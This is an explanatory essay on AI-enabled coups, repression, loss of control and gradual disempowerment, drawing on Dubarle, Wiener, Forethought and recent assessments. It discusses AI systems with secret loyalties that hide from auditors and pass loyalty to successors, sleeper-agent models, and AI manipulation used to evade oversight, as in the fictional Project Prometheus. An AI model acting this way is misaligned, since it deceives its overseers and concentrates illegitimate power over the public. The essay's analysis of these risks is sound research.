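# The risk that AI will be used to control or manipulate society, or will come to control it

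## What are the dystopian scenarios, and where did they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as writing, planning or forecasting. Many proposals for governing AI rest on the fear that a few people, a state or AI systems themselves could come to control a whole society, or manipulate it without people noticing. This fear is about as old as the electronic computer, and a French newspaper printed an unusually complete version of it in 1948.

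### Dubarle's machine for governing

On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar and, according to Futuribles' author page *DUBARLE Dominique*, a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. The historian Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that almost no true computers existed anywhere at the time, and none in France.

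Dubarle asked whether engineers could one day build a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. He began with devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns. They estimated where a pilot would most probably be a moment later, based on the type of plane, its course so far and the fact that he knew he was under fire. So a machine could forecast human behaviour, at least in terms of probabilities. A chess-playing machine, which Dubarle thought feasible, would show that a machine could also pick the most favourable move. Finally, he drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games, which studies how players should act when each one's result depends on what the others do. Dubarle held that public affairs are games of this kind, though with incomplete rules, many players and a great deal of data. A state that gathered enough information on production, markets and opinion could then work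 out how people would probably respond to each measure, and choose accordingly.

Dubarle wrote that such a state would be "the best-informed player" at every level, and the only one to co-ordinate all the partial decisions. (Wiener later used this English wording. The French text, which the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), has *le meneur le plus avisé*, closer to "the shrewdest leader of the game".) Everyone else would have to choose between immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan. Dubarle stressed that this would follow from the game itself, with no violence from outside.

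Dubarle also saw obstacles to such forecasts. One was the volume of information required. Another was that a forecast holds only while the rules of the game hold, and in politics the players change the rules as they react to each result. His example was the recent American election of November 1948, which Harry Truman won after the Gallup poll had pointed to his defeat. Dubarle thought that only two conditions could make the predictions stable. In the first, the mass of players is ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, and that player may also find a way of "paralyzing the consciousness of the masses". In the second, people have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players for the sake of stability.

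"Ignorant" translates the French *inconscience*, which is closer in meaning to unawareness than to lack of schooling. People must either fail to notice that someone is steering them or agree to it. Most of the modern debate is still about one of these two conditions.

Dubarle thought the result might be a world state "worse than hell for every clear mind". He soon became less alarmed. According to Triclot, Dubarle wrote in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

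### What Wiener feared instead

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950; revised 1954) quoted the review at length and answered it. He did not believe that the machine could rule, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of the independent purpose of a human being and could not take account of the wide range of things people might do. He argued that a machine could dominate a society only if the differences between individuals first disappeared. Wiener found this reassuring, since no society had reached that state. By the same reasoning, though, a ruler whose machine predicts badly can try to improve its predictions by making people more uniform.

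Wiener himself feared two things. A person or a "block of human beings" might use such machines, which were helpless by themselves, to increase their control over everybody else. Or political leaders might govern without the machines, using techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought this was already happening. He saw machine-like groups of men on both sides of the Cold War making policy with the help of game theory, and he extended the point to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood.

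The drawback of counting a ministry as a machine is that much of the danger is then plain bureaucracy, which a rule that applies only to computers will miss. But Wiener was right that the harm he described, people treated as "cogs and levers and rods", does not depend on whether a computer or a ministry does the calculating.

He was less dismissive of machines that learn. A machine that could not learn would carry out its orders literally, he wrote, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for money through his son's death. A learning machine was more like the genie in the bottle, and might not decide as its owners would have. His confidence therefore rested on the weakness of the machines of the day, and it faded as machines improved.

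By the end of the decade, a learning program for draughts could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of working and instruction. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took this as proof that machines can escape the fully effective control of their makers. He thought this could end badly for two reasons. First, people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but still understand it too late to intervene, as a slow driver may see a wall too late to avoid it. Second, a machine might pursue the wrong purpose. One trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. He concluded that a machine's owners had better be sure that the purpose they put into it was the one they really desired.

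The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had imagined machines conquering mankind. In the earlier book Wiener had advised readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, but now he wrote that Butler's catastrophe "comes nearer and nearer" as machines improve. The draughts program was weak evidence for that, but it did support a narrower claim, that the maker of a learning machine may be unable to foresee what it will do. This claim has become the core of the modern worry about AI systems taking control.

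### Two assessments

Two international bodies have recently tried to sum up what scientists know about these dangers, and much of the later discussion draws on their work. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a survey that governments started at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts took part, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. A British government institute helps to run the secretariat. The writers had full discretion over the content, and they make no policy recommendations. The report covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. It uses evidence published before December 2025, so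 its account of what AI can do is already a year behind.

Some members of the writing group helped to develop the scenarios below, including Tom Davidson, who has written on coups, and David Duvenaud, who has written on the gradual loss of human influence. Another member, Sayash Kapoor, is a well-known sceptic of the more dramatic forecasts.

The other assessment is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025, in resolution 79/325, to document scientific evidence, agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They affirm broad agreement with the findings but are not expected to endorse every point. The preliminary report covers more topics than the safety report, including human rights, the economy and democracy,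 but in less depth. The United Nations (2026) said the first full report would come out in 2027.

Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, several other experts worked on both, and both groups summarise largely the same research.

### The machines Wiener did not have

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its task from data instead of following instructions that somebody wrote. Most current models are networks of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers show the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. In later stages, developers reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance, so Wiener's point about foresight applies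 more strongly to these models than it did to draughts programs.

According to Bengio and colleagues, training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few can afford. According to the United Nations panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China 15%, and private firms produced 91% of notable models. Dubarle assumed that the state would own the machine, but at present the owners are mostly companies.

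An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. A simple chatbot gives advice that a person may or may not follow, whereas an agent can act in place of an employee or official by sending messages, moving money or passing work to another agent.

Wiener's worry about purpose is now called the problem of alignment. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what those responsible for it intend. Bengio and colleagues point out that these intentions may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. The distinction matters for questions of power because a system perfectly aligned with a dictator is a better tool of dictatorship.

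### Four scenarios

The modern fears differ in who holds power at the end and in whether anybody seizes it.

| Scenario | Who holds power at the end | How it comes about | What Wiener thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | A small group | The group seizes power illegitimately and relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters | Foresaw that a group might use machines to control the rest; in his reply to Dubarle he did not discuss machines replacing its supporters |
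| Repression with AI | The existing government | The government uses AI to watch, predict and punish its population | Foresaw it, and thought that leaders could rule mechanically even without machines |
| Loss of control | AI systems | AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it | Dismissed it in his reply to Dubarle, took it seriously by 1960 |
| Gradual disempowerment | No person or group in particular | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and human influence declines with no seizure of power | Foresaw part of it, in his warning against leaving choices to machines |

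Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part, and the fear is that AI will remove the need for them. Repression with AI also raises the worry of lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it. Gradual disempowerment is the most recently named scenario and the hardest to picture, because each step may look like a sensible saving.

In both the coup and repression scenarios, the AI does what the people controlling it want. Better alignment would therefore help prevent loss of control but do nothing to stop a coup, and it might make one easier by giving the plotters more reliable AI. People who worry mostly about losing control of AI will fund alignment research, while those who worry mostly about how people will use it will ask who gives the AI its orders and who can check those orders.

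Of the two assessments, the one by Bengio and colleagues has sections on manipulation, loss of control and human autonomy, but none on people seizing power. It uses the term "passive loss of control" for a society that relies too heavily on AI for its decisions, which is close to gradual disempowerment. The UN panel's assessment does address human power, warning that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Researchers have measured this concentration, but the warning about what it could enable is a forecast.

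Real cases will be harder to classify. Suppose an elected government leaves most of its decisions, from the budget to parole, to an AI system that one company runs. Ministers sign off on its recommendations. Nobody has broken a law, and voters can still vote the ministers out.

This is already power concentration, a shift of political, military or economic power to very few people or organisations, because the company can change or withdraw the system. Which scenario it fits depends on facts that outsiders would struggle to see. If the company has given the system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and uses it to take over the government's decisions, it is a coup, however quiet. If ministers use the system to find and punish their opponents, it is repression. If the system pursues aims that neither the company nor the government gave it, and nobody can regain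 control of the decisions, it is loss of control.

Without evidence of any of these, the case is best classified as gradual disempowerment, in which elections continue but decide less. A practical test of how far this has gone is whether a new government elected on a promise to stop using the system could do so. It would need officials who still know how to draw up a budget and enough technical staff to judge what the system had been doing. The United Nations panel reports that most governments in advanced economies already lack the staff they need to understand rapid technological change.

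This scenario resembles Dubarle's condition of goodwill, in which people leave their decisions to a privileged player because that is convenient and seems to work. Wiener objected that anyone who throws responsibility onto a machine without knowing how the machine decides will find that responsibility coming back "seated on the whirlwind".

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Dubarle's other condition was that people do not notice. So manipulation is better understood as a method than as a fifth scenario. Plotters could use it to prepare a coup, governments could use it to keep a population quiet, and Bengio and colleagues note that it could help AI systems evade human oversight.

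They define manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or behaviour, in order to achieve a goal, without their full awareness or understanding. They define rational persuasion as influencing people by honest and rational arguments, so that they authentically endorse the new belief. The first definition depends on what the person knows about the influence, and the second on the quality of the arguments and what the person thinks of the belief afterwards, so they aren't opposites. An honest argument from someone who hides their motive seems to meet both definitions, while an open appeal to fear may meet neither.

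"Full" awareness is also a demanding standard, because few people could fully explain why they changed their minds about anything. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer who wants to train a model to avoid manipulation must first decide what counts as true, and whether to serve what users want in the moment or what they would want after reflection.

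In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, 2,190 people each discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI system instructed to reduce that belief. After three rounds, belief had fallen by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. One participant believed that burning jet fuel was not hot enough to melt the steel of the World Trade Center. The system agreed that the fuel burns at up to 1,000 degrees Celsius and that steel melts at around 1,500, but explained that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees, so a building can fall without its steel melting.

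This was rational persuasion, judged by the quality of its arguments. The facts were true, the reply conceded what was correct in the objection, and the lasting effect suggests that people endorsed the new view after they had time to think. But the system was instructed to change users' minds, and a user who did not know this lacked full awareness of the influence. That is enough for manipulation on a strict reading of the definition. Somebody also chose which belief to argue against, and an operator with other aims could pick true facts just as carefully to leave a false impression.

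The strict reading is too broad, because it would condemn many teachers and doctors. It makes more sense to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. A participant who knew about the instruction could still judge the argument on its merits, since steel weakens at 650 degrees either way. Bengio and colleagues present this conversation alongside a fraudulent email that an AI system wrote for a particular target, with praise for the person's recent paper, an invitation to collaborate and a link to click. The email would stop working if the target knew where it came from.

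Some companies tune AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, to keep people talking. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which such products fostered psychological dependence, though the developers may never have intended it. Even a user who knows exactly what the app is for can be unable to stop using it, and researchers have not agreed on whether to call that manipulation.

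## How could a small group use AI to seize power?

Until now, anyone who wanted to rule a country has needed the cooperation of many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world, published the paper, though Davidson and Finnveden did most of the work while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

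Their argument has four premises:

1. To seize a country and hold it, a leader needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse.
2. AI will become good enough to do these people's jobs.
3. Armies, governments and AI companies will give it those jobs.
4. Some of these systems will obey one person or a small group, whatever the law requires.

If all four hold, a handful of people could take over a country without persuading anyone else to support them. If they had the strongest AI, they might not have to wait for armies to adopt AI, because they could build their own weapons.

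### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Coups can still succeed, and Forethought cites a count of more than 200 that did between 1950 and 2010. But attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even an officer who wants to join a coup has good reason not to if he expects to be alone.

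After a coup succeeds, the public can still strike or refuse to obey. That works only as long as the new ruler needs the people who are striking.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. Slave societies are hard to reconcile with this view, since they depended on the work of slaves and treated them terribly. The argument that AI could enable a coup needs only the weaker claim that people whom a ruler needs can sometimes refuse, which the rarity of coups in mature democracies supports.

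The claim that AI could replace these people is a forecast. Forethought has in mind systems that beat top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots able to do a soldier's work. In April 2025 it described such systems as far beyond the AI of the day, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain. Replacing physical work looked harder. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1, but robots that match people at every task would require significant further progress.

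### Three ways to do without them

The simplest way is to use an AI workforce that openly answers to one leader. Forethought imagines a scenario in which an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order, and that may be enough for a coup.

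This is hard to prevent because a head of state has legitimate authority over the army. Military robots would be useless in a war if they refused every legally doubtful order, but dangerous if they gave way whenever a commander insisted. Someone must also decide in advance whose interpretation of the law the robots will follow in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree.

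An AI system with a secret loyalty bypasses even a well-designed chain of command, because it appears to serve the army or ministry that bought it while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try to secure such loyalty. Because developers use AI to help build the next generation of AI, a disloyal system could put the same loyalty into its successors, which might end up in weapons years later.

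Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Forethought cites these as proof that an AI secretly loyal to one person is more than speculation. It concedes that in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that slipping it into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. Experiments have shown that a model can hide its aims, but it is still a forecast that somebody will plant such a loyalty in a system that a government relies on.

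It is uncertain whether auditors could find a secret loyalty in an AI model. They may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its training data. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes a warning from the stock-market filing of Anthropic, a leading developer, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list even remote risks in such filings, and this warning covers much more than secret loyalties. Still, an outside auditor with less access than the developer is unlikely to verify a model's behavior any better.

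A few people could also keep the strongest AI to themselves. If everyone had it, different groups could hold each other in check. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the developers into one national project for security. Access could narrow within each developer too. In 2025, many employees could use models with few safety restrictions. If AI takes over the research, the company may no longer need those employees, and only executives or senior officials may have full access. They could also hide how capable their best models were. When Forethought published its study, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models used only internally.

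### Project Prometheus

Forethought uses a fictional scenario, beginning in 2030, to show how these dangers could combine. The US government merges the development of the most advanced AI into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. The programme produces an AI system that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

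He then begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Reeves gives the order, and each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations run rigorous security tests but find nothing, because the programme is so far ahead of them. The armed forces begin to use drones, tanks and communication networks that carry the hidden loyalty. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots that the generals cannot override to surround the White House, and declares himself head of state.

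Reeves doesn't plan a coup at the start. He begins with a fear that many people would share, and by the time he acts on it, his only adviser is an AI he controls. The authors think many leaders would likewise seize power only if a clear opportunity came their way.

At least six things have to happen for Reeves to succeed. The government has to put one man in charge of one programme. The researchers have to leave without any of them raising the alarm. The loyalty has to survive each new generation of AI, and every outside tester has to miss it. The armed forces have to rely on this single source for most of their equipment, and the remaining human troops have to fail to stop the robots. If, for illustration, each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 12%. At 90% per step, it is about 53%. People whose estimates for each step are close can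 therefore still disagree widely about how likely the story is.

Reeves's path is also only one of several. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

| Route | What happens | Must the armed forces already use autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The weapons obey one leader, even when the order is illegal | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | The weapons obey someone outside the chain of command | Yes |
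| Hacking | An attacker disables some weapons and takes control of others | Yes |
| Secret build-up | A company or official uses AI and robots to make a private arsenal | No |

AI could also help with a traditional coup. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and use it to falsely tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This counters the expectation of failure that deters potential plotters. The scenario needs no robots and seems to require the least future technology of all the scenarios.

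An elected leader might be able to seize power without force. He could use AI to plan campaigns, find loopholes in the constitution and selectively prosecute opponents with legal powers that governments often lack the staff to use fully. If taxes on AI companies could fund the state, he would also depend less on the prosperity of ordinary taxpayers. Similarly, political scientists have found that governments with large oil or mineral revenues often become less accountable.

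### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong that links to Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely these routes are. The estimates come from one person, who posts under the username "nonplus" and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem.

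Most of the 23% comes from routes in which a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. The author gives the highest estimates to two of them. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, an elected leader forms an alliance with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The main reason given for this estimate is that a company's own government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

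The figures rest mostly on intuition. The author says the ranges are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model, and the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence, and there is no record of past cases to check the figures against. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because it depends on a reason others can examine, namely that governments have armies and companies do not.

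The 23% is also not the probability of an AI-enabled coup. It would exclude a general who used AI to seize one middling country, because he would not control humanity's future. An autocrat already in office who won the race for AI would count, even if he had never staged a coup.

The 23% figure is also not an overall forecast, since it applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. The unconditional figure is 23% multiplied by the chance of superintelligence this century and by the chance that developers solve alignment if it arrives. The two sets of assumptions below are illustrative and don't come from any forecaster.

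| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives this century | 90% | 50% |
| Developers solve alignment, if it arrives | 70% | 40% |
| Both conditions hold | 63% | 20% |
| Fewer than 25 people control the future | 14.5% | 4.6% |
| Part of this due to company leaders acting alone | 5.0% | 1.6% |

These results are minimums, because they leave out any chance of such rule when one of the conditions fails. If that chance were 2%, the totals would rise to about 15.2% and 6.2%. A higher chance of solving alignment also raises the result. In set B, doubling that chance to 80% doubles the result to 9.2%.

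Some readers have asked whether a human coup might be a lesser evil than an AI takeover. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post that introduced the Forethought study, one reader supposed that humanity would lose a tenth of the future's value under the rule of a small group and nearly all of it under the rule of AI. A human coup that ended the race to build AI would then be a good thing for anyone who put the risk of an AI takeover above 10%. In reply, someone pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI with their weapons, and could not easily use people to control it, since most people would oppose them. An attempted coup could therefore make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. The figure of a tenth is also open to doubt, as the post mentions an earlier argument that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI doing so.

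Many of these sources come from the same small circle, so their agreement does not mean that separate groups have reached the same conclusion. Hadshar, for example, co-wrote the coup study with two others and also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of the problem for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours.

### Who has the computing power?

Researchers can measure at least one kind of concentration, that of the computing power used to train and run AI models. The United Nations panel puts the United States' share at 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The panel adds that most countries depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect.

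Compute is much more concentrated than wealth. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. If AI does most of the work in an economy or an army, the distribution of compute will matter more than it does today.

But these percentages show only where the machines are, not who commands them or how much of a country's computing power its government could use against its own citizens. Several competing companies share the American 75%, and no single person can direct all of it.

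Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, argues that the US strategy ties the state to a handful of private firms that answer to shareholders, whereas China has eliminated the tension between public and private. If so, China's leaders may have more control over their country's 15% of computing power than an American president has over America's 75%. China would then find it easier to direct its AI companies if it wanted to overtake the democracies, but on these figures it would start with a fifth of the American computing power.

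### Would armed forces automate without safeguards?

Three of the four military routes would work only if armed forces widely adopted fully autonomous weapons before settling who controls them. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious, but thinks a war or the threat of one could rush them. Officials might then dismiss the risk of a coup as theoretical and worry more about defeat by a rival.

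The argument gives too little weight to the officers' interests. A robot army that answers only to the president takes power from generals first, so they have strong reasons to insist on a share of control. Armies already divide command among many people, which gives them a model for doing this. This protection fails if the president has dismissed the officers who object. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president forces loyal AI systems on the civil service despite public protest and resignations, and a president who could do that might try it with the army.

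Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so automating only part of a military might be enough. The comparison is imperfect because troops who stood aside in the past were often avoiding a fight with fellow soldiers. Troops facing machines might be more willing to fire, or more afraid, and no historical case can settle which.

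Current military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Without an operator, the machine would have to refuse illegal orders, which requires good judgement. Kornbluh reports that when the evaluator Vals tested leading models in simulated combat, they picked civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets. The simulation tested the choice of targets, not loyalty, but models that target ambulances are unlikely to judge reliably whether an order is lawful during a constitutional crisis.

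### Would a government stop a company in time?

An AI company lacks a state's courts, police and army, which is a good reason to rate its chances of seizing power below a president's. But this reasoning holds only if the government notices the threat and acts while it still can.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts for *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026). Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace and that AI developers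 were already gaining power relative to the public sector.

This is evidence of weak oversight today. It is less useful for predicting what a government would do if a company threatened the government's survival, because a government can neglect risks to the public and still react quickly to a threat to itself.

The greater difficulty is that the government may depend on the company by then. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) expects that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, for example to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. If one company's systems became far better than all others, the police and the army would have to use them. If those systems followed the company's chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, Cotra writes, the state would be in the hands of something like foreign double agents. The company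 could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government acts too late to stop a company from seizing power. The company automates its own research, replaces all its employees and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. Much of this may be legal. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. The government's best chance to intervene was earlier, when the factories still looked like a commercial success.

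Governments can also intervene by taking control of AI companies. A reader who replied to Cotra thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise them, with the executive branch deciding in detail what the systems should aim for. That would remove the danger from a company's chief executive but give the same systems to a head of government, and most of the risk that nonplus estimates involves heads of government. Fear of a coup could speed up such a takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* warned that leaders who believed in the danger might respond by installing their own allies at AI companies.

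An alliance between a president and a company also requires the two to get along. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for how such risks will arise. It is also a sign that a leading developer and its government can fall out, which gives each some reason to watch the other. Whether this protects the public depends on who wins and on whether courts and legislators have any say in the matter. (The proposed safeguards mostly try to divide control in this way.)

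### Would rival developers keep each other in check?

No developer is currently far ahead. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. If a company turned its AI against the state, the state would have systems almost as good, supplied by competitors with strong reasons to help.

Cotra doubts that this will last once AI does most of the research on AI. Companies might stay the same number of months apart, but each month would bring much more progress. If research became 20 times faster, a three-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. Kornbluh cites an early sign of a speed-up, a finding by the evaluator METR that progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled in speed, chiefly because AI now does a larger share of the research. At double the pace, a three-month lead is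 worth six months of progress at the old pace, which rivals could still make up.

Nobody knows how far this acceleration will go. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note, lists several things that could happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). One possibility is that not much happens, with bottlenecks slowing further progress, competitors soon catching up, and governments adapting easily. In that case the rivals would keep each other in check. The argument that a single company could stage a coup depends heavily on the opposite assumption, that a small lead quickly becomes an overwhelming one.

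As Cotra points out, a tighter race between AI developers leaves less time to make their systems safe, so a policy that lowers the risk of a coup by keeping developers at similar levels could raise the risk of losing control of AI. Competition also offers little protection against a government that merges the companies or gives all its contracts to one of them.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not carry over to vast AI workforces. In a scenario she describes, Americans still vote, choosing whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and they go along with the system because they are getting richer. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe.

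Cheap AI could make such a group easier to expose. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes citizens who use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements, work that used to take time and expertise. This would help most where the public can see the decisions and remove the people who make them. Citizens would also need AI that the oligarchs do not control, which is another reason the number of surviving independent developers matters.

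## Does AI strengthen repression, and could such rule become permanent?

To keep power against people's wishes, a government has to find its opponents and stop them from organising. This used to take a large staff to listen to calls, read letters and follow suspects. AI can do much of this work more cheaply, and researchers have measured some of the effect on protest. The claim that AI could make a tyranny permanent is a forecast, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

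### From a social media post to an arrest

For a long time governments could collect far more data than anybody could read. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much the US National Security Agency was gathering. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that the agency then struggled to justify the programme to Congress. It had spent billions of dollars and could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali terror group al-Shabab.

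Ball, who reported on the leak for the *Guardian*, thinks language models remove this limit because they can analyse the material as it comes in. He imagines the US government using them against protests over immigration raids:

1. Agencies collect public posts about the protests and compare them with commercial data that they have bought legally.
2. Software links anonymous accounts to real people. Someone who once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service may have given away their name and perhaps their home address. The account's contacts then lead to other people.
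3. Fake personas run by AI, with months of posts behind them, join the protesters' private chat groups and pick up meeting places, times and unguarded remarks.
4. Police load the names and faces into recognition systems before the march. They get an alert when one of these people crosses a police line, and make mass arrests.

The third step probably saves the most labour. An undercover officer can keep up a false identity in only a handful of groups, but in Ball's story the FBI runs hundreds of personas in different cities.

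The story is hypothetical, though Ball writes that all the technology for it exists and is in widespread use. That may be true of each part, but errors accumulate when an agency combines them. If linking accounts, judging intentions and recognising faces each worked 90% of the time, and failed independently, the combined system would be right about only 73% of people. That error rate would be a serious problem if the government had to convince a court, but would matter little if it only wanted to keep people off the streets.

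Russia has already used face recognition to prevent protests. According to The Signal (2023), the authorities first used it to identify and detain people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began to intercept protesters before demonstrations could take place.

### Crude systems can be enough

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems across countries, including the one in Moscow. It follows each system through ten stages, from the first idea and the purchase to testing, safeguards and current use. At each stage, it looks for features that help a government coerce people, escape accountability, keep safeguards that exist only on paper, control information, punish people in advance, or exclude minorities. Its sources include technical audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism.

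| System | Where | Official purpose | Among the study's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying security threats | Simple rules, with no machine learning, determine whom police detain |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying for the metro by face | By 2022 police had detained 141 people for protesting after identifying them through it |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifying militants as targets | About 10% of identifications were wrong |
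| Flock Safety cameras | More than 6,000 US cities | Reading number plates to fight crime | Officers give vague reasons for their searches, which makes audits useless |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion and Britain has no specific regulation |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often; the city dropped it |

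Sania and colleagues conclude that a system can serve authoritarian ends without being accurate or advanced. Xinjiang is their clearest example. The cameras there use sophisticated computer vision, some of it designed to recognise members of the Uyghur minority, but the later processing of the data is primitive. The signs of criminality have included people's emotions and changes in their facial expressions, and officials can also enter religious activity, such as donating to a mosque. A government that wants to intimidate a whole people loses little if it detains the wrong members.

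Human checks did not reliably make up for poor accuracy. The Israeli army says that its analysts verify each of Lavender's targets against international law and its own directives. Investigative reports cited in the study found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on a target, just long enough to confirm that it was male. (Lavender is a weapon of war, so it is weaker evidence about how governments treat their own citizens.)

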